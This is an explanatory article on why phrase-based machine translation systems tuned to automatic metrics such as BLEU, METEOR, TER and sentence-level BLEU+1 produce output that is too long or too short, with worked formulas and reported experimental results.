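# Why translation systems tuned to an automatic metric produce output of the wrong length, and what this shows about proxy objectives

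## What does it mean to tune a translation system to a metric?

Tuning a translation system to a metric means choosing the internal weights that give its output the best score on that metric. The metric is a formula that scores the output by comparing it with a human translation. Developers have relied on such metrics since the early 2000s, both to tune systems and to compare them. Tuning makes the metric a proxy objective, which is a measurable score that people optimise in place of the goal they care about. Here, that goal is a translation that serves its readers.

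Tuning usually improves translations, but it has also led to output that was far too long (under a metric called METEOR), slightly too short, or, for a few systems, very long and nonsensical. Length is useful for studying such failures because words are easy to count and the formulas behind the older cases are short enough to work through by hand.

### The phrase-based model

Most of the well-documented cases come from phrase-based statistical systems, the standard technology until about 2016. *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) set out the basic design. The system cuts the source sentence into short runs of words, looks up a translation for each run in a large table, and may reorder the translations. These "phrases" need not be grammatical units. For example, the table can list "there is" as a translation of the German "es gibt" (literally "it gives"). In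 the paper's German–English tests, phrases of at most three words were enough for top performance.

The table offers several translations for most phrases, so a single source sentence has an enormous number of possible translations. Each candidate is a hypothesis. The system chooses among them by a weighted sum:

score(e) = λ₁h₁(e, f) + λ₂h₂(e, f) + … + λₘhₘ(e, f)

Here f is the source sentence and e is the hypothesis. Each h is a feature, a number that measures one aspect of the hypothesis, and each λ is the weight on that feature. The system outputs the highest-scoring hypothesis it can find. Most features are logarithms of probabilities, so the model is called log-linear.

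Four kinds of feature matter here. The translation model measures how often the chosen phrases were translations of each other in a large collection of existing translations. The language model measures how probable the hypothesis is as text in the target language, regardless of the source. The reordering model lowers the score of hypotheses that move phrases far from their original places. The word penalty counts the words in the hypothesis.

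The system needs that last feature because a language model gives every word a probability below 1 and multiplies them, so each extra word lowers the total and the system favours short output. *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* (Neubig and Watanabe, 2016), a survey of twelve years of work on tuning, gives this as the usual reason for adding a word penalty. Koehn and colleagues had multiplied the probability of a hypothesis by a constant for each English word to "calibrate the output length". The constant was usually above 1, which favours longer output. In logarithms, such a constant adds a fixed positive amount per word, so the "penalty" is often a bonus. *Improved Minimum Error Rate Training in Moses* (Bertoldi, Haddow and Fouet, 2009) points out that only the sign of the weight determines whether the feature favours longer or shorter output.

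### How one weight sets the length

The example below uses the German sentence "es gibt hier leider noch ein Problem" (word for word, "it gives here unfortunately still a problem"). To keep the arithmetic simple, it combines all the probability features into one number with a weight of 1, and w is the weight on the word count. The log-probabilities are invented, and bold marks the winner in each column.

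| Hypothesis | Words | Log-probability | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 1.2 | Score at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| there is a problem | 4 | −6.0 | **−6.0** | −1.2 | 2.0 |
| unfortunately there is still a problem | 6 | −8.0 | −8.0 | **−0.8** | 4.0 |
| there is unfortunately still a problem here at present | 9 | −12.5 | −12.5 | −1.7 | **5.5** |

The system drops half the message when w is 0, produces a decent translation when w is 1.2, and pads the translation when w is 2. The output changes at w = 1 and again at w = 1.5. All three columns use the same phrase table and language model.

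This holds whatever numbers we choose. Let h be the log-probability of a hypothesis and |e| its number of words, and suppose the system picks e at weight w and e′ at a larger weight w′. Then h(e) + w|e| ≥ h(e′) + w|e′|, because e won at w, and h(e′) + w′|e′| ≥ h(e) + w′|e|, because e′ won at w′. Adding the two inequalities cancels the log-probabilities and leaves (w′ − w)(|e′| − |e|) ≥ 0, so e′ is at least as long as e. Raising w therefore never shortens an output, as long as the other weights stay fixed and the search finds the top-scoring hypothesis. The same w applies to every sentence, so wherever output lengths change across the corpus, they increase.

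No other feature controls a property of the output so directly. Changing the language model's weight replaces a word in one sentence and reorders two phrases in another, with mixed effects on quality. Length is therefore the easiest property for tuning to change, and if a metric responds to length at all, the optimiser can exploit that response by adjusting a single number.

### The tuning loop

Developers train the translation model on hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of translated sentences, but they fit the weights on a separate tuning set. Neubig and Watanabe explain that a phrase table stores long phrases from its training text, so weights fitted to that same text would rely on stored phrases that never appear in new sentences. A tuning set typically has about a thousand source sentences, each with at least one human translation, called the reference.

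Bertoldi and colleagues describe their implementation of the procedure for Moses, a widely used open-source translation system. The system translates the tuning set with its current weights, keeps the k best hypotheses for each sentence (100 or 200 in their tests), and adds them to those from earlier rounds. An optimiser then looks for weights that would put hypotheses with high metric scores at the top of those lists. The system repeats the cycle with the new weights until the weights stop changing. This took five or six rounds when the optimiser kept the hypotheses from all earlier rounds.

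The lists are only a sample of what the system can produce, and the sample can be misleading. In the Spanish–English test by Bertoldi and colleagues, the second round produced weights so bad that the score fell almost to zero. They did not settle on a cause, but noted that Macherey, Och and colleagues (2008), in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*, had seen the same drop and attributed it to overfitting. This could happen because weights that do well on a few hundred listed hypotheses per sentence may, in a fresh search, produce a terrible one that was not on the list. Once that hypothesis is added to the list, the next round can find weights that avoid it.

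For years the usual optimiser in this loop was minimum error rate training (MERT), introduced in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003). MERT searches directly for the weights that give the best metric score on the whole tuning set. Ordinary gradient methods fail at this because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the top-ranked translation of every sentence unchanged, so the metric stays constant until the weight crosses a threshold, where it jumps.

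MERT uses those jumps. If one weight varies and the others stay fixed, each hypothesis's score is a straight line whose slope is the value of that weight's feature. In the table above, the slopes are 4, 6 and 9, and the winning lines cross at 1 and 1.5. Between crossings the winner stays the same, so the metric does too. The algorithm therefore collects the crossing points for all the sentences, computes the metric once for each interval between them, and moves the weight into the best interval before turning to another weight. For a given set of hypotheses, this search is exact along one weight, but the search over all the weights can stop at a combination that no change to a single weight improves, even though a better combination exists.

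MERT can tune only a handful of weights. Later methods scale to thousands, and some, such as pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO), need a separate score for each sentence, which matters below. Neural systems have since replaced phrase-based ones, and they have millions or billions of parameters, too many for anyone to inspect one by one. The older cases remain useful because a phrase-based system has few enough weights that a person can compare the word penalty before and after tuning.

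### BLEU and the brevity penalty

Developers most often tuned to a metric called BLEU. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed it because human evaluation took weeks or months, while developers needed to check the effect of daily changes.

BLEU is based on precision, the share of the words in the hypothesis that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the words in the reference that also occur in the hypothesis. Leaving out doubtful words tends to raise precision, while adding guesses tends to raise recall, so the two push length in opposite directions. BLEU applies precision to n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, with n from 1 to 4. Single-word matches measure whether the content is there, and longer matches measure whether the wording is fluent.

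A bad translation can get a perfect score under plain precision. Papineni and colleagues give the example of the hypothesis "the the the the the the the" for the reference "The cat is on the mat". All seven words occur in the reference, so precision is 7/7. BLEU prevents this by clipping, which counts a word as matched at most as many times as it occurs in a reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so precision drops to 2/7.

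Clipping does nothing about output that is too short. The hypothesis "of the", set against a reference of sixteen or more words that contains the phrase, has a single-word precision of 2/2 and a two-word precision of 1/1. The traditional remedy would be to add recall. Papineni and colleagues decided against it because BLEU allows several references for each sentence, and a good translation uses only one of the wordings they offer. If the references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the hypothesis with the highest recall is "I always invariably perpetually do". They used a brevity penalty instead:

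BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Each pₙ is the clipped precision for n-grams of length n, c is the number of words in the output, and r is the number of words in the reference (if there are several, the one closest in length to the output). They reasoned that long output needs no separate penalty because surplus words already lower precision. In a shorter paper, *Machine Translation Evaluation*, Papineni (2002) compared the brevity penalty to "a cheating detector".

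Suppose the reference is "unfortunately there is still a problem here" (7 words) and the hypothesis is "there is still a big problem" (6 words). The reference contains five of the hypothesis's six words, three of its five two-word sequences, two of its four three-word sequences and one of its three four-word sequences. The product 5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3 is 1/12, and its fourth root is 0.537. The brevity penalty is exp(1 − 7/6) = 0.846. BLEU is 0.537 × 0.846, or about 0.45.

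Most readers would call "unfortunately there remains a problem here" the better translation. But none of its three four-word sequences occurs in the reference, so p₄ is zero, which makes the product and the score zero too. This happens very often with single sentences, and when it does, an optimiser cannot use the score to distinguish a nearly correct translation from gibberish.

Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for a whole corpus, not single sentences. They sum the matches and the totals over the corpus before dividing. If the two hypotheses above made up a small corpus, the pooled precisions would be 10/12, 6/10, 3/8 and 1/6, and BLEU would be 0.36, whereas the average of the two separate scores is 0.23. They also sum lengths over the corpus, because a penalty computed sentence by sentence would heavily penalise short sentences that miss by a word or two. One sentence can then be two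 words short if another is two words long. An optimiser that works sentence by sentence can't balance lengths this way. It also has to deal with the zeros, commonly by using BLEU+1, which adds one to every match count and every total.

### Measuring length

The length ratio is the number of words in the hypothesis divided by the number in the reference, so a ratio of 1.0 means they are the same length. For a corpus, it equals c/r, and the brevity penalty depends only on this ratio. The penalty multiplies the score by 0.95 at a ratio of 0.95, by 0.89 at 0.9, and by 0.78 at 0.8.

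Verbosity is the number of words in the reference divided by the number in the source. Hypothesis verbosity is the same ratio with the system's output, the hypothesis, in place of the reference. If the source has 20 words, the reference 24 and the hypothesis 21, the verbosity is 24/20 = 1.2, the hypothesis verbosity is 21/20 = 1.05, and the length ratio is 21/24 = 0.875. Verbosity is a property of the tuning data, so it is fixed before the system translates anything.

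Suppose the output is too short and someone appends one useless word to one sentence. The logarithm of BLEU's brevity penalty rises by about r/c². The denominator of each of the four precisions rises by one, which lowers the average of their logarithms by slightly more than 1/c. For sentences of 25 words, the gain is larger than the loss whenever the length ratio is below about 0.94, so adding filler to output that is clearly too short raises its score. Once the ratio passes 1, the brevity penalty stays at 1 and a useless word only lowers the score. Corpus-level BLEU thus has a fairly sharp turning point near the right length. This fits the report by Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, that MERT tends to show no length bias in their experience and experiments.

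### Why the score is only a proxy

Papineni and colleagues treat a metric as a predictor of human judgement and evaluate it by how well it predicts. BLEU initially did well by this standard. They had people rate five sets of translations from Chinese, three by commercial systems and two by human translators. BLEU correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of judges who read only the English, and at 0.96 with those of judges who also knew Chinese.

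Five points are few for a correlation, though the companion paper found similar values for Arabic, French and Spanish. A more serious limit for tuning is that BLEU was new, so nobody had yet tuned any of those systems to it. The correlation describes translations that people and machines produced without aiming for a high BLEU score. It does not guarantee that searching thousands of hypotheses for the highest score will find the ones readers like best. The score also depends on the references. The stronger of the two human translators scored 0.35 against four references and only 0.26 against two.

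Mauser, Hasan and Ney (2008), in *Automatic Evaluation Measures for Statistical Machine Translation System Optimization*, showed how much the choice of metric affects output length. They tuned one Chinese–English system separately to several metrics and ran each version on the same test set of about a thousand sentences. The system averaged 31.8 words per sentence when tuned to BLEU. It averaged 29.2 when tuned to translation edit rate (TER), which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, and 27.4 when tuned to word error rate, a stricter edit count that does not allow blocks of words to move. The longest of these outputs is 16% longer than the shortest, though only the tuning metric differed.

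The output is short because of how word error rate is calculated. It divides the number of edits by the length of the reference, so an empty translation has an error rate of exactly 1, while a long and bad one can score well above 1. The BLEU version scored best on BLEU, with 35.9 against 33.2 for the word-error version, where higher is better. The word-error version scored best on word error rate, with 61.0 against 63.1 for the BLEU version, where lower is better. It also narrowly beat the TER version on TER, by 55.5 to 55.7. Mauser and colleagues considered the translations comparable in quality, but they reported no human ratings and no average length for the references. Their experiment is strong evidence that the choice of metric affects output length, but it provides little evidence about which length was right.

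Song, Cohn and Specia (2013), in *BLEU Deconstructed*, argue that tuning tests a metric harder than evaluation does, because an optimiser encounters output that evaluation data never contain, such as empty sentences, enormously long ones, and those produced when the language model has a negative weight. They tuned a German–English system to five variants of BLEU and asked people to rank the results. The system tuned to a variant without clipping did not pile up common words like "the", although the missing clipping should have allowed it to, and the judges ranked it almost level with the system tuned to ordinary BLEU. Song and colleagues think the longer n-grams prevented the problem, since a string of repeated function words matches hardly any of them. Whether a flaw in a metric causes a failure therefore depends on what the rest of the formula allows. Another variant replaced precision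 with recall, and the system tuned to it wrote the longest sentences of the five.

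## Why does tuning to METEOR make translations too long?

METEOR rewards recall, which BLEU leaves out. The settings that agree best with human judges give recall most of the weight and penalise a useless word very little, so tuning favours extra words, even ones that are much more likely to be wrong than right. The recall variant of BLEU had a similar effect, but METEOR is better documented, and its formula shows exactly when an extra word raises the score.

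### How METEOR scores a translation

Meteor 1.3 (Denkowski and Lavie, 2011) starts by aligning the hypothesis with the reference. Two words match if they are identical, share a stem ("translate" and "translated"), or are synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database. Phrases can also match through a paraphrase table, which has 5.27 million pairs for English.

Each word can be matched only once, which guards against repeated words much as clipping does in BLEU. The algorithm picks the alignment that covers the most words, breaking ties by choosing the one with the fewest chunks. A chunk is an unbroken run of matches in the same order in both sentences.

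Precision P and recall R come from weighted counts of the matched words:

P = Σᵢ wᵢ · [δ · mᵢ(h_c) + (1 − δ) · mᵢ(h_f)] / [δ · |h_c| + (1 − δ) · |h_f|]

R = Σᵢ wᵢ · [δ · mᵢ(r_c) + (1 − δ) · mᵢ(r_f)] / [δ · |r_c| + (1 − δ) · |r_f|]

Here h_c and h_f are the content words and the function words (such as "the" and "of") of the hypothesis, r_c and r_f are those of the reference, and mᵢ counts the words covered by matches of type i. The weight wᵢ is the credit for that type. In the default English version it is 1 for identical words, 0.8 for synonyms and 0.6 for shared stems and paraphrases. The parameter δ sets how much a content word counts relative to a function word. The score then follows in three steps:

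Fmean = P · R / (α · P + (1 − α) · R)

Pen = γ · (ch / m)^β

Score = (1 − Pen) · Fmean

In the fragmentation penalty, Pen, m is the number of matched words and ch is the number of chunks. The parameter α divides the weight between precision and recall. The two count equally when α is 0.5, and Fmean equals recall when α is 1. Denkowski and Lavie fitted the default version to human rankings of translations, which for English gave α = 0.85, β = 0.20 and γ = 0.60.

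The reference used earlier for BLEU was "unfortunately there is still a problem here". The hypotheses "there is still a big problem" and "unfortunately there remains a problem here" each have six words, five of which match the reference in two chunks. If all words count equally and only identical words match, METEOR gives both an Fmean of 0.73 and a final score of about 0.37. BLEU gave the first 0.45 and the second zero, so METEOR is the more sensible measure for single sentences like these.

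### When an extra word raises the score

Suppose again that all words count equally. A hypothesis of h words has m matches with a reference of r words, so P = m/h and R = m/r. Putting these into the formula and cancelling gives

Fmean = m / (α · r + (1 − α) · h)

The hypothesis length h appears only in the term (1 − α) · h. With α at 0.85, each extra word adds 0.15 to the denominator, while each extra match adds 1 to the numerator.

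Write D for the denominator, and add one word that has probability q of matching. The expected Fmean becomes (m + q) / (D + 1 − α). This is larger than m/D whenever q · D > (1 − α) · m, which is the same as

q > (1 − α) · Fmean

If a reference and a hypothesis have 20 words each, with 12 matches, Fmean is 0.6 whatever the value of α. Adding another word raises the expected Fmean if its chance of matching is above 9% with α at 0.85, or above 30% with α at 0.5. If the system adds five words and one of them matches, Fmean therefore rises with α at 0.85 and falls with α at 0.5.

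| Hypothesis (reference of 20 words) | Fmean at α = 0.85 | Fmean at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words, 12 matches | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 25 words, 13 matches | 0.627 | 0.578 |
| 40 words, 14 matches | 0.609 | 0.467 |

In the last row, the hypothesis is twice as long as the reference and eighteen of its twenty added words are useless, yet it gets a slightly higher Fmean than the original at α = 0.85.

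The word weights don't remove this incentive. A function word's lower weight reduces the gain from a match and the penalty for a mismatch in the same proportion, so the threshold for adding one is the same as for a content word. An extra word can also match as a synonym or as part of a paraphrase, though for less credit.

The output can grow only so far, because the matches cannot outnumber the words in the reference. The chance that one more word matches therefore eventually drops below the threshold, so the formula predicts output that is too long by some fraction.

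### What the fragmentation penalty changes

A stray match usually forms its own chunk, which raises the penalty. An unmatched word also raises the penalty if it splits a chunk, but not if it falls at the edge of one.

Suppose the 12 matches above form four chunks, and the five extra words add one isolated match, for 13 matches in five chunks. With the settings fitted to rankings, the final score still rises, from 0.311 to 0.316, although the penalty removes most of the gain. One reason is that β is low. The ratio ch/m rises by 15%, but because it is raised to the power 0.2, the penalty rises by only 3%.

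With a larger γ, the same five words can lower the score instead of raising it. If α is 0.85 and β is 1, they raise the score by about 3% when γ is 0.28 and lower it by about 4% when γ is 1. An older version of METEOR set γ to 0.28 for English and 1 for French, and measured output lengths reflect the difference.

### The Urdu–English experiment

To test METEOR as a tuning target, Denkowski and Lavie built a phrase-based Urdu–English system and tuned it with MERT to BLEU, TER and four versions of METEOR. They had fitted one version to rankings, one to ratings of adequacy (how much of the meaning survives), and one to H-TER, which counts the edits a person makes to correct the output. They designed the fourth for tuning and balanced it by setting α, γ and δ to 0.5 and β to 1. Because MERT's results vary from run to run, they tuned to each metric three times and averaged the runs' scores on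 two test sets, one of newswire and one of weblogs.

| Tuned to | α | BLEU, newswire | TER, newswire | BLEU, weblogs | TER, weblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | – | 23.67 | 72.48 | 17.10 | 76.28 |
| TER | – | 25.35 | 59.72 | 17.07 | 64.32 |
| METEOR, H-TER version | 0.40 | 25.23 | 66.71 | 18.12 | 70.47 |
| METEOR, balanced version | 0.50 | 24.89 | 69.54 | 18.07 | 73.83 |
| METEOR, adequacy version | 0.75 | 22.86 | 77.27 | 16.76 | 81.63 |
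| METEOR, ranking version | 0.85 | 19.28 | 94.64 | 14.34 | 98.86 |

The TER columns show the number of edits per 100 words of reference, so lower is better and an empty translation would score 100. On weblogs, the system tuned to the ranking version did only slightly better than that. On newswire, it even scored lower than the BLEU-tuned system on METEOR 1.2, the previous version of the metric (49.78 versus 50.45).

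Across the four METEOR versions, BLEU falls and TER rises with every increase in α, on both test sets. We would expect this from the threshold, because each surplus word lowers BLEU's precision and adds a deletion to TER's edit count. But Denkowski and Lavie don't report output lengths, and wrong words or scrambled order would also raise TER, so the table is only indirect evidence of excess words. The versions also differ in β, γ and δ, so α may not be responsible for the whole effect.

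*The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* (Cer, Manning and Jurafsky, 2010) tests α more cleanly. It tunes to METEOR twice, once with the standard English settings, where α was 0.8, and once with only α changed, to 0.5. Lowering α cut TER from 84.7 to 74.9 for Chinese–English and from 52.8 to 45.8 for Arabic–English, and BLEU improved in both cases.

Cer and colleagues say that a high α favours longer translations, but they don't report lengths either. They tuned the Chinese–English system five times to each of several metrics, from different starting points. When they tuned to standard METEOR, the runs' scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 on METEOR and 3.7 on TERp, an extended version of TER. With α set to 0.5, the standard deviation on TERp was only 0.2. This is probably because standard METEOR gives similar scores to outputs of quite different lengths,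 so the output length from each run is partly luck.

### How much longer is the output?

He and Way (2009), in *Improving the Objective Function in Minimum Error Rate Training*, measured output length after tuning phrase-based systems with MERT to BLEU, TER and METEOR 0.7. For French and English, they tuned on 1,000 sentences and tested on another 1,000, with one reference per sentence. For Chinese–English, they had several references per sentence. The table gives the length ratios on the test sets.

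| Tuned to | French–English | English–French | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| METEOR | 1.09 | 0.96 | 1.21 |
| METEOR with γ = 1 | 1.03 | – | 1.13 |
| TER | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

Tuning to METEOR made the English output 9% and 21% too long, but the French output came out slightly short. He and Way suspected the fragmentation penalty, because this version of METEOR set γ to 1 for French and only 0.28 for English. When they used 1 for English as well, the excess fell to 3% and 13%.

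The lower γ therefore caused a good part of the excess, but not all of it. For Chinese–English, the change also raised the score on the original METEOR slightly, from 46.40 to 46.48, so the additional eight words per hundred had not improved the score even on the metric used for tuning.

He and Way think multiple references amplify the bias of both METEOR and TER. Their data can't show whether they are right, because the language pair changed along with the number of references.

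One of the paper's sample sentences shows how the excess arises. The reference translation has 21 words, counting punctuation marks, and includes "we should not go over the top with extreme actions". The TER-tuned system produced 20 words, including "must not exceed certain limits extreme through actions". The METEOR-tuned system produced 27, including "careful not to go beyond certain limits as a combination of extreme actions".

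If only identical words count as matches, the shorter version has 15 matches and the longer one has 16. The seven extra words add only one match, "go". At α = 0.85, that match is enough to give the longer version the higher Fmean, 0.731 against 0.719. At α = 0.5, the shorter version scores higher, with 0.732 against 0.667.

*Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* (Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel, 2015) mentions reports of "pathological verbosity" from tuning to recall-oriented metrics such as METEOR, citing a technical report by Denkowski and Lavie on their French–English and Haitian–English systems. The term fairly describes the Chinese–English output, which has one extra word for every five in the reference, but it seems strong for an excess of 9%.

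### Why TER pulls the other way

TER counts four kinds of edit:

TER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) / r

A shift moves a block of words and counts as one edit, however long the block is. The denominator doesn't depend on the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's length affects the score only through the number of edits.

Adding a word to the hypothesis saves an insertion if the reference has that word at that point and the hypothesis lacked it. If the word is wrong but fills a gap, the number of edits stays the same, because one substitution replaces one insertion. If there is no gap, the extra word has to be deleted, which adds an edit. On average, an extra word reduces the number of edits only if it is more likely to be right than surplus.

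If an added word can only be right or surplus, it must be right more than half the time to be worth adding under TER. In the 20-word example, the threshold was 9% under METEOR and 30% under the balanced version. A word with a 40% chance of being right and a 60% chance of being surplus is therefore worth adding under both versions of METEOR but not under TER.

He and Way give an example in which the reference is "The house is small". The hypothesis "That is a small house" needs three edits, for a TER of 0.75. The hypothesis "The house" needs two insertions, for a better TER of 0.5, although it leaves out that the house is small.

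A balanced METEOR does not automatically fix this. With α at 0.5 and equal word weights, the two hypotheses tie at an Fmean of 0.667, and the fragmentation penalty puts "The house" ahead because its two matches form a single chunk. The version fitted to rankings scores the complete sentence higher, by 0.29 to 0.26. So the heavy weight on recall is useful because it penalises missing content.

The measured lengths are consistent with this arithmetic. In He and Way's experiments, TER-tuned output was too short in all three language pairs, by 23% for Chinese–English. Mauser and colleagues also measured shorter output with TER tuning.

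### Why agreement with human judges did not prevent this

By 2011 several metrics agreed with human judges better than BLEU did, yet most developers still tuned to BLEU. The organisers of WMT, an annual workshop on machine translation, pointed this out in the *Invitation-only Task* (2011). They invited metric designers to tune a common system to their own metrics, and had people compare the resulting translations. They hoped that tuning to a metric that agreed better with human judges would also produce better translations.

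Denkowski and Lavie explain why a metric that works well for evaluation may not work well for tuning. In an evaluation, a metric scores the single best output of each system, and most of those systems had been tuned to BLEU. Designers set the metric's parameters to distinguish between such outputs. In tuning, however, the metric scores any translation the optimiser can find.

Tuning to BLEU tends to give output of about the right length, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.02 in He and Way's results. At that length, α has little effect on Fmean. If h equals r, Fmean is m/r for every value of α. With a reference of 20 words and a hypothesis of 21, moving α from 0.5 to 0.85 raises Fmean by less than 2%. With a hypothesis of 40 words, the same change raises it by 30%.

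Human rankings of ordinary output therefore help to set α only for translations that differ slightly in length. When the difference is small, the longer translation may well have left nothing out, and people would be right to prefer it. Stanojević and Sima'an (2015) say in *BEER 1.1* that recall matters much more than precision for human judgement. Fitting a metric to such rankings produces a high α, which the optimiser then applies to lengths that the judges rarely saw.

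METEOR also agreed with human rankings less closely than the phrase "high correlation" suggests. Denkowski and Lavie measured this agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that the metric orders as people did minus the share it orders the other way. When they fitted METEOR 1.3 to English rankings from 2009 and tested it on those from 2010, τ was 0.343. This means the metric ordered about two pairs in three as people did, so an optimiser has many opportunities to find output that the metric scores wrongly.

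Tuning to BEER, a metric that Stanojević and Sima'an trained on human rankings, also made translations too long. In WMT's 2014 evaluation, BEER had the best average agreement with judges on single sentences across ten language pairs. But when they tuned a system to it, the length ratio was 1.157, compared with 1.03 for tuning to BLEU. After they adjusted BEER's weights to remove the preference for recall, the ratio was 0.997.

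Denkowski and Lavie's own table doesn't fully support their conclusion that the versions of METEOR that do well on other tasks do poorly in tuning. The version fitted to H-TER beat the balanced version on BLEU and TER on both test sets. Its α of 0.40 also came from human work, but that work was correcting translations, which requires deleting every surplus word. A metric's fit to human judgements may matter less than whether those judgements penalised extra words.

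It is harder to tell how much the extra length makes the translations worse for readers. Cer and colleagues asked online workers to choose between pairs of translations of 200 sentences. For Arabic–English, the workers preferred the BLEU-tuned system to one tuned to METEOR's ranking version in 62% of cases, a clear difference. For Chinese–English, they preferred it in 54.5%, which could be chance. Lowering α from 0.8 to 0.5 in standard METEOR had greatly improved TER, but workers preferred the resulting translations in only 54.5% of judgements for Chinese and 51.5% for Arabic, and neither result is statistically significant.

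Earlier studies had found that TER and TERp agreed with people more closely than BLEU did, but for Chinese–English the workers preferred the BLEU-tuned system to the TERp-tuned one in 57.5% of cases. They chose the system tuned to METEOR's ranking version over the TERp-tuned one in 60% of cases. These results are what one would expect if people mind missing words more than extra ones, but they can't show that without the output lengths.

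## Why does a smoothed ranking objective make translations too short?

Pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO) usually tunes to BLEU+1, a single-sentence version of BLEU that adds one to every match count and every total. In experiments by Nakov and colleagues, systems tuned this way produced translations with 2% to 5% fewer words than the references. The researchers considered three possible causes: the way PRO picks its training examples, the ones BLEU+1 adds, and the sentence-by-sentence scoring. Their results suggest that the sentence-by-sentence scoring is the main cause, though PRO's own procedure seems to make the effect larger.

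### The balance in BLEU

BLEU holds length in place by setting precision against the brevity penalty. The balance is easiest to see with single words only. If m words of a hypothesis match, c is its length and r the length of the reference, the score up to c = r is

exp(1 − r/c) · m/c

If m stays fixed while c changes, the slope of the logarithm of this score is r/c² − 1/c. The slope is positive while c is below r and reaches zero at c = r. Beyond that point the penalty stays at 1 and m/c falls, so the score peaks exactly at the length of the reference. (With longer word sequences included, the peak lies slightly lower, as the earlier calculation for 25-word sentences showed.)

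The peak is lopsided, however. Suppose the reference has 20 words and 12 words of the output match it, however long the output is. The score is 0.600 at 20 words, 0.597 at 18 and 0.545 at 22. Two missing words lower the score by less than 1%, while two surplus words lower it by 9%.

On a whole corpus this matters little. BLEU compares only the total lengths, "to allow some freedom at the sentence level" (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002, *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*). PRO removes that freedom because it scores each sentence separately.

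### How PRO learns from pairs

*Tuning as Ranking* (Hopkins and May, 2011) proposed PRO for systems with thousands of weights, such as one for each pair of frequent words in the two languages. Hopkins and May made artificial data from a known set of weights and tested whether MERT and PRO could recover those weights. MERT got rapidly worse as the number of weights rose from 10 to 1,000, while PRO recovered them almost perfectly.

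PRO keeps the tuning loop described earlier and replaces only the step that chooses new weights. That step has four parts:

1. For each source sentence, draw 5,000 random pairs of hypotheses from the lists of all rounds so far.
2. Discard the pairs whose BLEU+1 scores differ by less than 0.05.
3. Keep the 50 remaining pairs with the largest difference.
4. Pool the pairs from all sentences and train a classifier to pick the hypothesis with the higher BLEU+1.

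Hopkins and May found these numbers by trial and error on one Urdu–English system. They favoured large differences because they wanted the system to separate good translations from bad ones and cared less about fine distinctions.

If x holds the feature values of the better hypothesis and x′ those of the worse one, the weights w rank the pair correctly when w · (x − x′) > 0. A linear classifier trained on the differences x − x′ therefore produces weights that the translation system can use directly. For stability, Hopkins and May moved the weights only a tenth of the way towards the new values in each round.

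The objective affects length through the word-count feature. If the better hypothesis has 18 words and the worse one 21, the word-count entry in x − x′ is −3, and lowering the word-count weight helps to rank the pair correctly. When shorter hypotheses are scored as better more often than they should be, the weight falls, which can make every translation shorter. The procedure never adds up the lengths of the chosen translations, so it can't detect when the total is too low.

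The scores that decide the winners come from BLEU+1, which replaces each precision mₙ/hₙ with

pₙ = (mₙ + 1) / (hₙ + 1)

where mₙ is the number of matching n-grams and hₙ the number of n-grams in the hypothesis. The brevity penalty stays as it was. The earlier hypotheses "unfortunately there remains a problem here" and "there is still a big problem" score 0.41 and 0.54 under BLEU+1, instead of zero and 0.45 under BLEU. PRO can now compare the first one with worse hypotheses.

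Hopkins and May point out that their method assumes the score of a corpus is the sum of its sentence scores, and that BLEU does not satisfy this assumption. The mismatch seemed not to matter in their tests, where PRO did about as well as MERT and MIRA on BLEU, or better, across three language pairs, two kinds of system and two sets of features. But they report no output lengths, and all their tuning and test data had four references per sentence, which later turned out to be the condition where the shortfall is smallest. Users of the Moses system did notice the shortfall. Nakov and colleagues mention that Moses has an option to run a few rounds of MERT after PRO, just to get the length right.

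### Swapping the objective and the optimiser

Nakov and colleagues used Moses to build Arabic–English systems on two collections, one from the NIST evaluations with four references per sentence and one from the IWSLT evaluation of translated TED talks with a single reference. They also repeated the IWSLT experiment with the tuning and test sets swapped. They allowed up to 25 tuning rounds with 1,000 hypotheses per sentence, and averaged the results of three runs.

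For comparison they used MERT and MIRA. MIRA also scores sentences one by one, but in company. Chiang, Marton and Resnik (2008), in *Online Large-Margin Training of Syntactic and Structural Translation Features*, describe a running pseudo-document O, a record of the lengths, n-gram totals and matches of recent output. After each sentence the algorithm updates it:

O ← 0.9 · (O + counts of the new translation)

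MIRA scores a hypothesis by adding its counts to O, computing BLEU on the result, and scaling the score up so that a single sentence still makes a difference. With the factor of 0.9, O settles at about nine sentences' worth of text.

Suppose those nine sentences contain 170 words against 180 in their references, and the next reference has 20 words. Lengthening the next hypothesis from 20 words to 22 raises the brevity penalty by about 1%, from 0.949 to 0.959. If the two extra words match nothing, they also lower single-word precision by about 1%, so the effects cancel. If the sentence were scored alone, the same two words would lower its single-word precision by 9%. The pseudo-document thus lets one sentence make up for others that were too short.

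In the decisive experiment, Nakov and colleagues swapped the objectives, giving PRO a pseudo-document and MIRA sentence-level BLEU+1. The table shows the length ratios on the tuning sets.

| Optimiser and objective | NIST | IWSLT | IWSLT reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO, sentence-level BLEU+1 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| MIRA, sentence-level BLEU+1 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.974 |
| PRO, corpus-level BLEU | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
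| MIRA, corpus-level BLEU | 1.006 | 1.002 | 0.998 |
| MERT, corpus-level BLEU | 0.997 | 1.005 | 1.003 |

All three optimisers produce translations within 0.6% of the right length when tuning to corpus-level BLEU. The two that can use sentence-level BLEU+1 produce translations that are too short when tuning to it, so the objective is enough to cause the problem.

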